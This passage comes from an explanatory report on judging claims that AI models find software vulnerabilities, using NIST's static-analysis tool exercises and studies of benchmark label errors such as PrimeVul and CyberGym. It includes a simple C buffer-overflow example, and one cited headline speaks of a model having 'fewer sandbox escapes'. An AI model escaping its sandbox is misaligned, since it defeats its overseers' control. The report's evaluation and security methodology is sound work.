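# Reporting standards for AI vulnerability-finding claims: lessons from the testing of static analysis tools

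## What is being claimed when an AI model is said to find vulnerabilities?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break a program's security rules, for instance by reading private data or shutting the program down. Programmers have long used automatic tools to search for such flaws, and AI developers now claim that their language models find them too. Some of these claims appear in launch announcements and running tallies of new flaws, and others in system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as technical reports on how developers build, test and deploy AI systems.

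The older tools that most resemble these models are static analysis tools, which search source code for flaws without running it. Researchers and government agencies have tested them since the early 2000s, and much of the vocabulary for judging the AI claims comes from that work.

### Three ways to search code

Here is a short function in the C language with a missing length check:

```c
void save_name(const char *input, size_t len)
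{
    char name[32];
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    /* ... */
}
```

The function sets aside 32 bytes for a name, then copies `len` bytes into them without checking whether `len` exceeds 32. If someone supplies 200 bytes, the copy runs past the end of that space and overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to take over the program. Adding `if (len > sizeof name) return;` before the copy removes the problem. Programmers still make this mistake. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software, and one entry, for the smart-card software OpenSC, is an unbounded `memcpy` into a 32-byte buffer.

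A static analysis tool reads source code much as a compiler does. *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a 2015 paper by Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes methods ranging from simple pattern matching to analysis of control flow (which statements can run after which) and data flow (where each value comes from and goes). A crude pattern matcher flags every `memcpy`, so it would also flag the repaired function. A flow-based tool maps the paths through the code, traces `len` to its origin and tests whether every path to the copy passes a check that keeps `len` at 32 or below. If any path lacks the check, the tool prints a warning with the name of the weakness, its location in the code and perhaps a suggested fix.

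The general problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can get it right for every program, so tools approximate. Suppose the length check sits in a different file, in the function that calls `save_name`. A tool that examines one function at a time will report a flaw that isn't there, while one that assumes every caller checks the length will miss the flaw when a caller doesn't. Design errors are even harder to find. Delaitre and colleagues cite a comparison by Kupsch and Miller in which tools found some of the simple coding errors that a thorough manual review had found, but none of the vulnerabilities that required a deep understanding of the code or design.

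Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. The example will probably crash when given a 200-byte name, and almost certainly will if the tester has turned on a memory checker, which halts the program at the first out-of-bounds write. The tester then has an input that reproduces the failure, which a static warning doesn't provide. But a fuzzer tests only the code its inputs reach, and a flaw that lets a stranger log in as administrator may not cause a crash.

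A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To make it search for vulnerabilities, developers build a harness of prompts, tools, code and checks that lets the model open files, compile and run the program, and read the output. In a good harness, the model can read `save_name`, infer that `len` comes from a network packet, write a packet with a 200-byte name and confirm the crash. Any result therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model may do much better or worse in another harness.

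Harnesses also differ in how much checking happens before something counts as a finding. The glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced before triage. Triage is the work of reproducing a finding, judging whether it is real and rating its severity. A reproducible crash and an untested guess therefore each count as one candidate.

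### Bugs, weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A bug is any coding error. A weakness is an error of a type that can harm security. The *CWE Glossary*, published by MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the standard catalogue of weaknesses, defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities "under certain circumstances". A vulnerability exists when those circumstances hold and someone can exploit the flaw to damage the software's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

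The missing check in `save_name` is a weakness wherever it appears. It is a vulnerability in a program where `len` arrives from the network, but not in one where the only caller passes in names of at most 16 characters from a fixed list, because no attacker can exploit it there. Many writers use such terms loosely. Delaitre and colleagues use defect, bug and weakness interchangeably, which is harmless in their paper but means that readers should not treat their counts as counts of exploitable flaws.

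The two main catalogues are CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), which numbers types of flaw, and CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which numbers individual publicly known vulnerabilities in particular products. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* includes among its examples CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, which covers the flaw in `save_name`. CWE types nest, which complicates scoring because a tool could correctly file the `save_name` flaw under either CWE-121, stack-based buffer overflow, or its parent, CWE-787. Delaitre and colleagues had to merge the types into 24 groups to avoid this problem.

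A CVE number is good evidence that a finding was real, but not proof. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign the numbers, many of which supply the software in question, need "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability but not a working attack. If they can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, they should assign a number anyway. The published record must name at least one product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it and cite a public reference, but it doesn't have to include a severity rating. Other parties may dispute a record, and the assigning organisation may later reject it.

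CVE numbers also don't match findings one to one. The CVE Program recommends separate numbers for flaws that developers can fix independently, and one finding in Anthropic's list, in the FreeBSD operating system, combines two flaws and has two CVE numbers. Some real vulnerabilities never get a number because the maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory.

### Counting right and wrong answers

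To score a search, an evaluator needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which vulnerabilities are in the tested code and where. For example, a hypothetical program copies data into a buffer in 1,000 places, 20 of which are vulnerable, and a tool reports 40.

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 16 true positives | 24 false positives | 40 |
| Not reported | 4 false negatives | 956 true negatives | 960 |
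| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

With TP, FP, FN and TN for the four inner cells, the usual measures are:

- Precision, the share of reported findings that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 16/40 = 40%.
- Recall, the share of the vulnerabilities present that the tool reported: TP / (TP + FN) = 16/20 = 80%.
- False-positive rate, the share of safe places that the tool wrongly flagged: FP / (FP + TN) = 24/980, or about 2.4%.

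The false-positive rate is the share of safe places that a tool wrongly flags, while one minus precision is the share of its reports that are wrong. Here the false-positive rate is only 2.4%, but 60% of the reports are wrong. A seller could truthfully advertise the 2.4% without disclosing how many false reports a programmer would have to read.

Precision also depends on what share of the tested places are vulnerable. On a test with 500 vulnerable and 500 safe places, the same tool with the same recall and false-positive rate would make 400 correct reports and about 12 wrong ones, and its precision would rise from 40% to 97%. Delaitre and colleagues point out that a useless tool that flags every place would reach 50% precision on an evenly split test set. On the 1,000 places in the table, it would reach 2%. Their remedy is an additional measure called discrimination, which counts a correct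 report only if the tool does not raise the same alarm on the safe version of the code.

The names of these measures are also confusing. Delaitre and colleagues call precision the "true-positive rate", a term that statisticians normally use for recall. Anthropic also uses it for a kind of precision, the share of findings that outside security firms confirmed out of those they reviewed. That share was 94.2% in November 2026, but it does not measure how many vulnerabilities the models missed. Nobody can calculate recall for real software of any substantial size, because nobody has a full list of its vulnerabilities.

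### Four kinds of claim

"Our model finds vulnerabilities" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The claim can refer to a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks built around flaws the testers already know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, with looser safeguards in the Mythos version) lists ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym among its cyber evaluations. To interpret such scores, a reader needs to know where the answer key came from, whether anyone checked it, and how many attempts and how much computing the model was allowed per task. The reader also needs the date on which each flaw became public, since a model whose training data included the CVE record may be repeating it. If the benchmark contains no safe code on which the model could raise a false alarm, the score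 at best measures recall, the share of known flaws the model found.

Counting new flaws in real software mostly avoids the problem of memorisation, because the flaws had not been published. But there is also no list of correct answers, so someone has to judge each finding. The total depends on which stage is counted. Anthropic's figures for its open-source programme range from 37,966 candidates to 629 patched flaws. To back up a count, a developer would have to report the number left at each stage, who judged the findings, how duplicates were handled, how much code was searched and how much the search cost. A large, well-checked count establishes that the system finds real flaws, but not what share of the flaws in the code it finds.

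Claims that one model finds vulnerabilities better than others are hard to support. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of June 2026, says Mythos 5 has "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". One day earlier, Schneier (2026) had written in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos, then available as an earlier preview version, finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Counts of flaws can't settle this disagreement, because different models searched different code on different budgets, and different people checked the results. Settling it would take a trial in which each model gets the same code and budget, and the same assessor judges all the findings without knowing which model produced them. Testers would also have to choose between one common harness, which isolates the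 model, and each developer's best harness, which compares what customers would use. The same controls are needed for claims that a model improves on its previous version, such as the better vulnerability discovery that Kovacs (2026) reports for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

Even a fair trial may not show that one tool is best overall. The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran nine static analysis tools on about 60,000 small artificial test cases covering 177 CWE types. According to Delaitre and colleagues, the ranking of the tools by precision and recall changed from one type of weakness to another. Language models could well show the same pattern.

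Finally, a developer may judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's safety policy calls for stronger precautions. In its card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make novel ones. A cybersecurity threshold could similarly be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without expert help.

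A few well-documented successes may be enough to show that a model has crossed such a threshold. Showing that it hasn't is much harder, because a search may fail due to a poor harness or a small budget. To conclude that a model falls short, testers need to write down the threshold before testing, use tasks hard enough to reach it, and make a serious effort to get the model's best performance.

### Why the older tests matter here

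Academic groups were testing static analysis tools in the early 2000s. Government bodies followed, including the NSA, with the study above, and NIST, which began a series of open exercises in 2008. In the NIST exercises, companies that made the tools ran their own products on the test code and submitted the output for analysis.

These testers faced much the same situation as readers of AI claims do today. A program produces a long list of statements about code, few people have the time or skill to check them, and someone with a stake in the result often runs the program. Delaitre and colleagues concluded that the ideal test code would be large and varied, resemble software in real use, and have every flaw already identified. No such code exists, and the available test sets have at most two of those properties. This is a limit of the test code rather than the tools, so it also applies to tests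 of language models. The NIST team also warned that reviewers annoyed by false positives may switch off the noisy rules and lose the correct warnings those rules produce. Anthropic likewise said in a 2026 update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws with Mythos, that the bottleneck was the human capacity to triage, report and patch.

The methods that testers developed to measure the precision and recall of static analysis tools also apply to language models, but the results they got in 2015 don't show how a 2026 model performs. A static analysis tool normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same code, whereas a language model may not. Unlike the tool, a model may also remember published flaws, which could inflate its score. But a model in a good harness can run the program and support its finding with a crash, which should remove many of the false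 positives common in older tools.

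## How can an evaluator know which vulnerabilities are in the code?

To calculate recall, an evaluator has to know how many vulnerabilities the code contains, and for most real programs nobody does. NIST worked on this problem for about fifteen years in the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), the open exercises mentioned earlier. Over six rounds, its researchers kept changing the kind of test code because each kind left an important question unanswerable.

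### The master list of 2008

The first round used six open-source programs, three in C and three in Java, each between 23,000 and 131,000 lines long. *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2008* (Okun, Gaucher and Black, 2009) describes the original plan. The analysts would pool the warnings from all the tools, merge those about the same flaw and decide which were correct. They could then score every tool against the resulting master list of weaknesses. Even if this had worked, the list would have left out any flaw that every tool missed, so measured recall would have been too high.

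NIST tried to list the vulnerabilities in the test code by having analysts review the warnings from static analysis tools. Nine participants submitted 47,925 warnings. Six analysts reviewed 5,899 of them, about 12%, mostly ones that the tools had rated as severe, and NIST abandoned the list.

The volume of warnings was one problem, and another was that many weren't simply true or false. Some were correct but useless, such as a general caution about a library function, given regardless of how the program used it. Others were correct but had no apparent relevance to security, and a few would have taken a very long time to settle. NIST eventually relabelled the warnings as "confirmed" or "unconfirmed", where "unconfirmed" covered both those that analysts thought were wrong and those they weren't sure about.

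The analysts also often couldn't tell how many flaws they were looking at. In the monitoring program Nagios, two functions free a piece of memory and then call a shared routine, which has two places that might use the freed memory. One tool reported all four combinations as separate warnings. These were false alarms, but if they had been real, it's unclear whether they should have counted as one flaw, two or four. In the web server Lighttpd, about 70 warnings concerned a single line that copies a string. Okun and colleagues estimate that only an eighth to a third of all weaknesses are simple, meaning that an analyst can tie each one to one or two statements and one CWE type.

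After the exercise, the organisers rechecked their labels for 30 warnings. They had wrongly marked five as true or false, and had failed to merge 13 with other warnings about the same flaw. Five errors in a sample this small are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%. The wrong verdicts roughly cancelled out, so the overall share of correct warnings barely changed. The merging errors mattered more, because they made the tools appear to agree with each other less than they did.

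### Three kinds of test code

By the fifth round, SATE V, the NIST team was choosing its test code by the three requirements described earlier: realism, enough flaws of enough types to support statistics, and known flaw locations. As it explains in *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, it used three test sets that each met two of them:

- Production software: the telephone-exchange program Asterisk, with more than 500,000 lines, and the network analyser Wireshark, with more than two million. Analysts judged a sample of 879 warnings.
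- Software with known CVEs: the same two programs, but scored only on publicly reported vulnerabilities that the team had traced to particular lines. The toolmakers also ran their tools on later versions in which developers had fixed those flaws.
- Synthetic code: the Juliet test suite, tens of thousands of small generated programs, each built around one weakness.

| | Production software | Software with known CVEs | Synthetic code |
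|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enough flaws for statistics | Yes | No | Yes |
| Known flaw locations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can measure recall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can measure precision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can measure discrimination | No | Partly | Yes |
| Can measure overlap between tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An analyst can estimate a tool's precision on production software by checking a random sample of its warnings. That sample isn't enough to estimate recall, which also depends on the flaws the tool didn't report. In code with known CVEs, the evaluator can check whether the tool found each listed flaw, but a warning elsewhere in the program may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody has reported yet.

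So measuring both the precision and recall of an AI vulnerability finder on the same real program takes a lot of extra work. If a developer reports both, the recall figure probably comes from synthetic code or a list of known flaws, and the precision figure may come from a different source.

### Pairing each flaw with its fix

The synthetic and CVE sets both pair a flawed version of the code with a fixed one. For `save_name`, the pair would be the original function and the repaired one. A tool gets credit for discrimination only if it flags the flawed version and doesn't raise the same alarm on the fixed one.

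Suppose a test set has 100 such pairs. A tool that flags all 200 functions has 100% recall and the undeserved 50% precision mentioned earlier, but its discrimination is 0% because it also flags every fixed version. A more selective tool might flag 40 of the flawed functions and the fixed versions of four of those 40. Its recall would be only 40%, but its precision would be 40/44, or 91%, and its discrimination would be 36%.

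In the sixth round, one tool reported 26 of 30 flaws that NIST had planted in the database engine SQLite, the highest recall of any tool (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023, *SATE VI Report*). But it raised the same alarm on the fixed code for 23 of those 26, so its discrimination was 10%, the lowest of the seven tools that found anything.

A tool can still get a discrimination score of 25% by guessing. If it flips a coin for each function, it will flag only the flawed version in a quarter of the pairs and only the fixed version in another quarter. Reporting both rates lets readers detect the guessing, and seems worth doing for any yes-or-no test of a language model.

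### What the Juliet scores meant

The NSA's Center for Assured Software created Juliet for the tool study described earlier. Each test case places its weakness in code with complicated control flow or data flow, and a manifest file lists the type and location of each known flaw. A script can therefore score thousands of warnings without a human reading them.

Eight tools analysed the suite in SATE V. The organisers replaced the product names with letters, and four of the results show how much the choice of measure matters:

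| Tool | Coverage | Applicable recall | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9% | 56% | 93% |
| B | 42% | 25% | 86% |
| E | 15% | 19% | 92% |
| G | 35% | 2% | 45% |

Coverage is the share of the suite's weakness types that a tool reports at all. Applicable recall is the share of flaws of those types that it finds, so a tool isn't penalized for missing types it doesn't look for. Tool F had an applicable recall of 56%, more than twice that of any other tool, but it covered only 9% of the types. Tool G covered many types but found almost none of the flaws. Both measures are legitimate, but Tool F's 56% on its own would badly mislead a buyer who wanted a general-purpose tool. A recall figure from an AI benchmark restricted to, say, memory errors in C would mislead that buyer in the same way.

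SATE V and SATE VI calculate discrimination with different denominators, so their figures can't be compared directly. A tool has to find a flaw before it can get credit for the pair, so discrimination as a share of all the flaws in the test could never exceed recall. Tool F has 93% in the discrimination column but a recall of 56%, so the denominator in SATE V must be smaller, presumably the flaws that the tool found. The SATE VI report divides by all the flaws, which explains part of the gap between its figures and the much better ones in SATE V. In SATE VI, for instance, the best tool on Wireshark found 17 of 75 bugs and told 15 of them apart from their fixes. That is 88% on what appears to be the SATE V definition and 20% on the SATE VI one.

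NIST's *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* reports that the tools generally had lower recall on the known CVEs than on Juliet's synthetic code, and that they produced more false positives on production software. It suggests that Juliet's simpler code may be the reason. Tool A was an exception and did better on the CVEs, so an evaluator can't estimate how a tool will perform on real software by lowering its synthetic score by a standard amount.

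Juliet's labels contained mistakes, even though a program had generated the code. SATE V used version 1.2 of Juliet. NIST corrected many errors in version 1.3, then ran that version through Frama-C in SATE VI. Frama-C is designed to warn about every bug, though some of its warnings are false alarms. The warnings led the researchers to 38 test cases in which the supposedly safe code was wrong. Using Frama-C and two other tools, they found thousands of problems in the manifest, which lists the known bugs. Benchmark authors who test language models on generated code would benefit from first running a tool like this on their "safe" samples.

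Synthetic suites can show, with little effort, which types of flaw a tool recognises and which complications make it fail, but not how much it would find in a real program.

### Planting flaws in Wireshark

For SATE VI, NIST tried to meet all three requirements by planting flaws in real software. The program would be realistic, there would be enough flaws, and the people who planted them would know where they were.

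The main test case was an old version of Wireshark. The researchers found 49 real vulnerabilities in its bug tracker and added 26 more. They wrote a program to search the source for suitable places to add bugs, such as calls to `memcpy` or loops that free memory, then planted them by hand. They thought a planted bug should fit into the program's existing data flow, trigger only on a narrow range of inputs (otherwise a developer would have noticed it), look like something a human would write, and come with an input that proves it is real. It also shouldn't hide another bug. If every input that reaches bug B first triggers bug A, a tool may stop at A and never reach B. The researchers got triggering inputs for almost all the bugs and recorded the steps in the code that lead to each one.

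Three of the eleven tools that analysed Wireshark found none of the 75 bugs. Among the other eight, recall ranged from 11% to 23% and discrimination from 8% to 20%. The small gap between the two measures suggests that when these tools reported a bug, they had usually detected the actual error rather than just flagged suspicious-looking code.

The planted bugs turned out to be much easier than the real ones. Leaving out the three tools that found nothing, average recall was 29% on planted bugs and 9% on real ones, and average discrimination was 27% and 6%. No tool did better on the real bugs. The table gives the number of bugs that each tool found, and the last three columns apply different rules for what counts as finding a bug:

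| Tool | Real bugs (of 49) | Planted bugs (of 26) | All 75, full match only | All 75, SATE VI rule | All 75, hints included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 19 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 25 |
| K | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| H | 3 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| G | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

(These letters stand for the SATE VI entrants, and needn't be the same products as the letters in SATE V.)

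Tool F would have ranked first in a test with only planted bugs, finding 42% of them, but it found one in 49 of the real bugs. Tool K came last on the planted bugs and tied for third on the real ones. The counts are too small for the exact order to mean much, but the planted bugs were clearly not a substitute for the real ones.

Delaitre and colleagues attributed some of the difference to complexity. They rated each bug by how hard it should be for static analysis to find, and a bug inside a single function usually rated low. Those eight tools found between 25% and 69% of the low-complexity bugs. At the highest level, which covered bugs whose presence no algorithm can decide in general, one tool found one bug and the rest found nothing. The planted bugs were simpler on average, even though nine of the 26 were nearly impossible to find. The researchers had created those nine by adding a large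 offset to a valid memory address (in one case, ten times the length of the packet data). This creates a real bug, but a tool that can't run the program has almost no way to tell that the new address is invalid. The researchers concluded that such bugs are of little use in testing static analysis tools.

The test cases in other programs had different faults. For SQLite, an automatic injector made the bugs, and many of them depended on a variable that no attacker could control. In 14 of the fixed versions, the dangerous line could never run, so a tool could correctly report nothing there without recognizing the fix. In Sakai, a Java course management system, the planted database flaws called an unsafe function, while the fixed versions called a different function that is safe by design. A tool that flagged every use of the unsafe function would have got full credit for discrimination. A fixed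 version tests whether a tool can recognize the repair only if it keeps the dangerous call and adds a correct check, as in the `save_name` pair.

NIST also used more than 350 bugs from programs that the US defence research agency DARPA had commissioned for its Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest between automatic defence systems. On a sample of 111 of these bugs, the tools that found any had recall of 1% to 13%. The toolmakers hadn't received the fixed versions, so nobody could calculate discrimination.

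Planting flaws gives the evaluator a complete record of what was added, and it works for comparing two versions of the same tool on the same kind of bug. But the evaluator still doesn't know how many other flaws the program already had. Planted flaws also can't support a claim about real vulnerabilities unless the evaluator includes some real ones in the same test, as NIST did, and reports the two sets of results separately. Delaitre and colleagues thought language models might help in future by writing small test programs more realistic than the template-based ones in Juliet.

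### How close does a warning have to be?

Knowing where a bug is doesn't settle whether a tool has found it. A tool may name the right line and the wrong weakness, or warn about a variable several steps before the damage occurs. In SATE VI, analysts followed each bug's recorded path through the code and put the tool's output on a five-step scale:

- Miss: no relevant warning.
- Hint: a warning that could indirectly lead a reviewer to the bug.
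- Partial: a related warning on one of the key steps.
- Alternate: the same bug, but on a different branch of the code.
- Match: the full path leading to the bug.

They counted the last three as true positives, or as false positives when the tool gave them for the fixed code.

The cut-off changes the results a great deal, as the Wireshark table shows. Tool F found 12 bugs under the SATE VI rule, but only one was a full match. If hints had counted, Tool D would have risen from 13 bugs to 25 and overtaken Tool C as the best tool in the test. None of the three cut-offs is obviously wrong. A hint may be enough for an expert who is auditing that file, but a programmer with hundreds of warnings to read will probably skip it.

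Evaluators of language models have to make the same choice, and it's arguably harder because a model writes paragraphs of explanation that can mention several possible flaws. A recall figure reported without its matching rule could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, and for Tool F it would be off by a factor of 12.

### Flaws that developers had already fixed

Outside NIST, researchers have mostly used flaws that developers had already found and repaired. The fix shows roughly where the flaw was, and the code before and after it provides a flawed and a repaired version. Zitser and colleagues did this in 2004 with known, exploitable buffer overflows from three internet server programs. The sophisticated tools of the time couldn't process software of that size, so the researchers cut it down to 14 small model programs, each in a vulnerable and a patched version.

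In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three widely used tools (Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs) on code from 15 full-size Java projects with 594 known bugs. To match warnings to bugs, they looked for warnings on the lines that developers had changed in the fix, and for warnings that disappeared after the fix. They then checked every candidate match by hand, since a tool can flag the right line for an unrelated reason. The three tools together found 27 of the bugs, or 4.5%. This figure is not an estimate of recall on vulnerabilities, because most of the 594 bugs were ordinary programming errors with no particular link to security, and many depended on what the specific program was supposed to do, which a general-purpose tool has no information about.

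*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free tools and one commercial tool on 192 vulnerabilities with CVE records in 27 C programs. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining several tools reduced this to between 30% and 69%, but increased the share of functions flagged by 15 percentage points.

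These tools look far better than the ones in SATE VI, which on average missed about 91% of the real Wireshark bugs. Some of the difference must come from the different tools and programs. The matching rule probably matters too, because Lipp and colleagues counted a bug as detected if a tool flagged the affected functions, which is easier than reporting a key step on the path to a particular bug.

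Known flaws are the best evidence on whether a tool can find the kinds of vulnerability that occur in practice, but they aren't a random sample of the flaws in the code, because somebody had to find each one first. Many developers already run static analysis tools before a release, and whatever those tools catch never gets a CVE number, so a test on CVEs may underestimate how well they work. Language models may score too high on such a test if they have memorized the published fix.

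### Can agreement between tools fill the gap?

A flaw is more likely to be real if two tools that work differently both report it. But agreement is of limited use as a substitute for ground truth, because tools often report few of the same flaws. In 2004, Rutar and colleagues ran five tools on five Java programs and found little overlap among the warnings. The NIST team saw the same in the production software of SATE V, and Habib and Pradel found that their three tools mostly caught different bugs. On such code, discarding every finding that only one tool reported would discard most of the correct ones.

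Overlap was much higher on the 75 Wireshark bugs in SATE VI. Tools E and H each found 12 bugs, and ten of these were the same. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Rutar and colleagues compared everything the tools reported, including false alarms and trivial complaints, whereas the SATE VI figures cover only correct reports of known bugs, many of which were planted and easy to find.

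Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An evaluator could try the same with flaws. If one tool finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and they have *m* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. We can check this method against the Wireshark data, where there were 75 known bugs. Tool C found 17 and Tool B found 13, with six in common, so the estimate is 17 × 13 / 6, or about 37. Tools E and H found 12 each, with 10 in common, so the estimate is 12 × 12 / 10, or about 14.

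The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to catch and that the two searches are independent. In practice, tools tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones, so the estimate is too low and any recall figure based on it is too high. Two runs of the same language model, or two models trained on similar data, would probably overlap even more in what they miss than Tools B and C did.

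## How reliable are the labels in the benchmarks used on AI models?

Benchmarks for AI vulnerability finders mostly take their labels from past security fixes, previously recorded crashes, flaws planted for a contest, or code written for the test. All of these sources have weaknesses, and NIST had already encountered several of them.

### Functions labelled from past fixes

In the labeling method that takes the least effort, a script finds the commit (a saved set of code changes) that repaired a known vulnerability and extracts every function the commit changed. The script labels the old versions vulnerable and the new ones safe. The model then receives one function at a time and has to classify it.

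This method mislabels functions when a commit does more than one thing. Suppose a developer adds the missing length check to `save_name` and, in the same commit, corrects a spelling mistake in `print_help`. The script finds two altered functions and labels the old `print_help` vulnerable. The benchmark then takes a point from a model that correctly calls it safe and gives one to a model that flags everything. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Croft and colleagues that 20% to 71% of the labels in such datasets were inaccurate.

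Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced PrimeVul, a better-labelled dataset. They paired each flawed function with its repaired version, as NIST had. They also tried to leave out any fix that changed several functions, which removes most cases like `print_help`. But this rule also excludes flaws that need repairs in several functions. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) argues that many real vulnerabilities depend on code outside the function that contains them.

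A single function may also be too small a sample to show whether it is vulnerable. Whether `save_name` is vulnerable depends on its callers, which aren't in the sample. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, studied 151 vulnerable functions from datasets of this kind and couldn't determine whether any of them was vulnerable without more context. This is a serious problem because it means the samples lacked the information needed to classify them correctly. The study also took 90 functions labelled secure, and for 82 of them it was possible to invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable. That result is less damaging, since the invented code needn't resemble anything in the real program.

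Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs. Four of the results show how a common score can mislead:

| Model | Pair correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 41% | 45% | 3% | 0.52 |

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R). When half the samples are vulnerable, a tool that flags everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives it an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2 got the same score largely by flagging both versions in 82% of the pairs. Across models and benchmarks, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and almost not at all with how often it got the pair right (0.16).

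The "pair correct" column measures what NIST called discrimination. Subtracting the reversed pairs removes what a model could get by guessing, and for 37 of the 68 models the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cichoń and Dmitruk also found that the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of pairs, because repairs usually add code. If a test shows both versions side by side, a rule that picks the shorter one as vulnerable would be right almost nine times in ten without analyzing the code.

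It's hard to know how much of the poor performance is due to the models themselves. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on these pairs, and some pairs probably can't be answered without the surrounding code. In 2024, GPT-4 got 13% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a later system, made up of several cooperating agents, that reached 64% on the same number of pairs by first working out what the code was supposed to do.

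Researchers have responded to the context problem in two ways. Some give the model the whole program. *RealVuln* (2026), for instance, uses 26 hand-labelled Python projects, with 120 traps where safe code looks dangerous. Others still give the model a single function but drop the yes-or-no label. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the model explains potential flaws, and the surrounding code determines whether they are real.

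### Known flaws reproduced by a crash

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found them by fuzzing, and they are mainly memory errors in C and C++. In the standard task, an agent receives the vulnerable source code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. A script runs the input on the program before and after the fix, and counts a success if only the unfixed version crashes.

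CyberGym gives the agent the whole program and doesn't need a human to judge the answer. But it also gives the agent a description of the flaw, so the score measures how well the agent reproduces known flaws, not how well it discovers new ones. Anthropic and other developers have used CyberGym in their system cards.

Of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5 did best, with 22.0%. In a 2026 run by Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 85.3%. They also audited every task to see whether the description, the recorded crash, the fix and the two program versions all concerned the same flaw. In 338 tasks, or 22.4%, something didn't match. Two problems caused most of the mismatches:

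- In 178 tasks, the supposedly fixed version still contained part of the flaw. The developers of the photo decoder rawspeed, for instance, added a check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the matching code for green ones. GLM-5.3 triggered the right flaw, but its input crashed both versions and so got no credit.
- In 110 tasks, the description and the fix concerned a different flaw from the recorded crash. An agent that followed the instructions could trigger the wrong flaw, and whether it got credit depended on what else had changed between the two versions.

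Wang and colleagues checked their data before release through a human review of 300 tasks. The review found that 96% of the descriptions were informative, but an informative description can still describe the wrong flaw.

Ding and Wu then checked whether GLM-5.3's successful inputs had triggered the intended flaw. Of 1,286 successes, 89 had triggered a different one, and the evidence was insufficient to tell for another 10. Without these 99, the score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. In the text-rendering library HarfBuzz, the target was a flaw in one type of font table, but GLM-5.3's input crashed an unrelated font parser. The input passed because the newer version also fixed that parser. As with the `print_help` problem, a change unrelated to the target altered the score.

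These figures are estimates. A language model did most of the labelling in two separate rounds, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the rounds disagreed. Reviewers then rechecked 90 of the other 1,400 tasks without seeing the labels, and overturned two labels. Nobody has independently validated the verdicts on which flaw each input triggered. Still, an error of six or seven points matters at scores this high because it could easily exceed the gap between two leading models.

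*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor benchmark with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. Agents must discover and patch flaws as well as reproduce them.

### Flaws planted for a contest

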